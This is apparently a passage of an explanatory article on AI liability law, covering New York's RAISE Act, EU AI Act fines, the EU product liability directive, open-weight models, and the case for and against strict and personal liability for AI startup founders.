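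New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered developers that had spent more than $100m on computing power for training. The state then amended it to use California's revenue threshold instead, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones. Neither law lets an injured user sue for damages over an unsafe model, and both penalize the developer, not its founder.

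The European Union's AI Act has no general exemption for small companies. Its requirements depend on what a system does, so an AI tutor that grades pupils' work would probably count as high-risk even if five people made it. But small companies face lower maximum fines. For banned practices, the maximum for a large company is €35m or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, while for a small one it is whichever is lower. A startup with annual revenue of €2m could therefore be fined at most €140,000 for a banned practice.

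The European rules most likely to help an injured family are in the new product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects, whatever the company's size. A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

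The directive makes one concession to small software companies. A larger company that uses a startup's software in its product can agree by contract not to recover its losses from the startup, though victims can still sue either of them. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Like the American laws, it does not make founders liable merely because they own shares.

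The medicine startup doesn't have to publish a safety framework in California, but the state's ordinary law on negligence and consumer deception applies to it. If it releases a new chatbot in Europe, it will also be strictly liable for defects there. A founder who hears that "AI regulation only covers the big laboratories" may therefore misunderstand the company's legal position.

### Would strict liability make companies more careful?

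Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a company was careless, which is hard when outsiders can't see the company's tests and there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. The company also has to pay for harm that reasonable testing didn't prevent, which gives a founder a reason to drop a product that such testing can't make safe. In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability for some AI harms. He also proposed extra damages when a company narrowly avoided a catastrophe too large for it to pay for, so that courts could punish dangerous risk-taking before a catastrophe happened.

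In practice, a claim that a chatbot's design was defective may be closer to a negligence claim than it sounds. To prove the defect, the victim often has to show that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. The two sides then argue about much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

People who oppose strict liability often worry about small companies. Suppose one pupil in 100,000 suffers a serious injury each year because of an AI tutor, and each injury costs $5m. A startup with 10,000 pupils faces an expected cost of $500,000 a year, or $50 a pupil, the same per pupil as a large company with ten million. But the startup's costs are much less predictable. The large company has about 100 claims every year and can plan for them, while the startup has one every ten years on average, and that one claim bankrupts it.

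Insurance could remove that disadvantage if it were available at a fair price. But an insurer knows much less about a startup than about a large company with years of claims, so it will probably charge the startup more for the same risk or refuse to cover it. Without insurance, strict liability would tend to favour large companies.

Liability is a harder problem for open models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights may earn nothing from them and can't control what others do with them. If the developer were strictly liable for every resulting harm, it would probably stop publishing, and researchers and small companies would depend more on the few laboratories that rent out their models. But a woman whose face appears in a fake nude image suffers just as much if the model was free. The European directive sensibly makes companies that build products on open models liable to their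 customers even when the model's developer is not. It offers much less to victims of people who run a model at home.

### Would personal liability make founders more careful?

The best argument for personal liability comes from deals like Google's with Character.AI, which reportedly made Shazeer a fortune and left the lawsuits with the company. If founders were liable for a share of their company's unpaid damages, they could not protect that money by leaving.

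The threat of a personal lawsuit would deter rich founders more than others. In the launch-or-wait example, a company worth $100m can spend $10m on a delay that cuts the chance of a $1bn disaster by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the founder owns 20% of the company. Waiting costs the founder $2m and, under limited liability, avoids an expected loss of only $0.3m (1.5% of a $20m stake). If the founder also had to risk $2m in savings, waiting would avoid an expected loss of $0.33m, and the founder would still launch. A founder with $300m in other assets would wait, because that would avoid an expected loss of $4.8m (1.5% of $320m).

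In these figures, losing everything counts as just a larger financial loss. Most people fear losing their home much more than this implies, so personal liability could make a founder of modest means wait even when launching is the better choice by these figures. It could also deter that founder from starting the company, even if the product would have helped far more people than it harmed.

California's experience gives some reason to doubt that investment would collapse. Until 1931, the state held shareholders liable for their company's unpaid debts in proportion to the stock they owned, and companies there still raised money. The economist Mark Weinstein found no sign that share prices rose when the state adopted limited liability. But few of those companies faced a claim close to $1bn from injured strangers. In the example, a founder with a 20% stake would owe $180m of the $900m that the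 company could not pay.

Liability for personal participation can reward founders for staying ignorant. A founder who delegates safety and never asks about it may be harder to sue than one who reads every test report and makes the final decision, because there is less evidence of personal involvement. Kentucky uses the warnings in the founders' own LaMDA paper as evidence against them, which may lead other researchers to publish fewer warnings.

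Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a founder should have known, as Florida's consumer-protection law does, or by holding directors responsible when they fail to set up a way for problems to be reported to them. A founder who asked for the tests, read the results and delayed a launch because of them should then be safer in court than one who never looked. Judges would also have to protect founders who make honest mistakes, because a founder who can be ruined for any wrong decision has little reason to record a difficult one.
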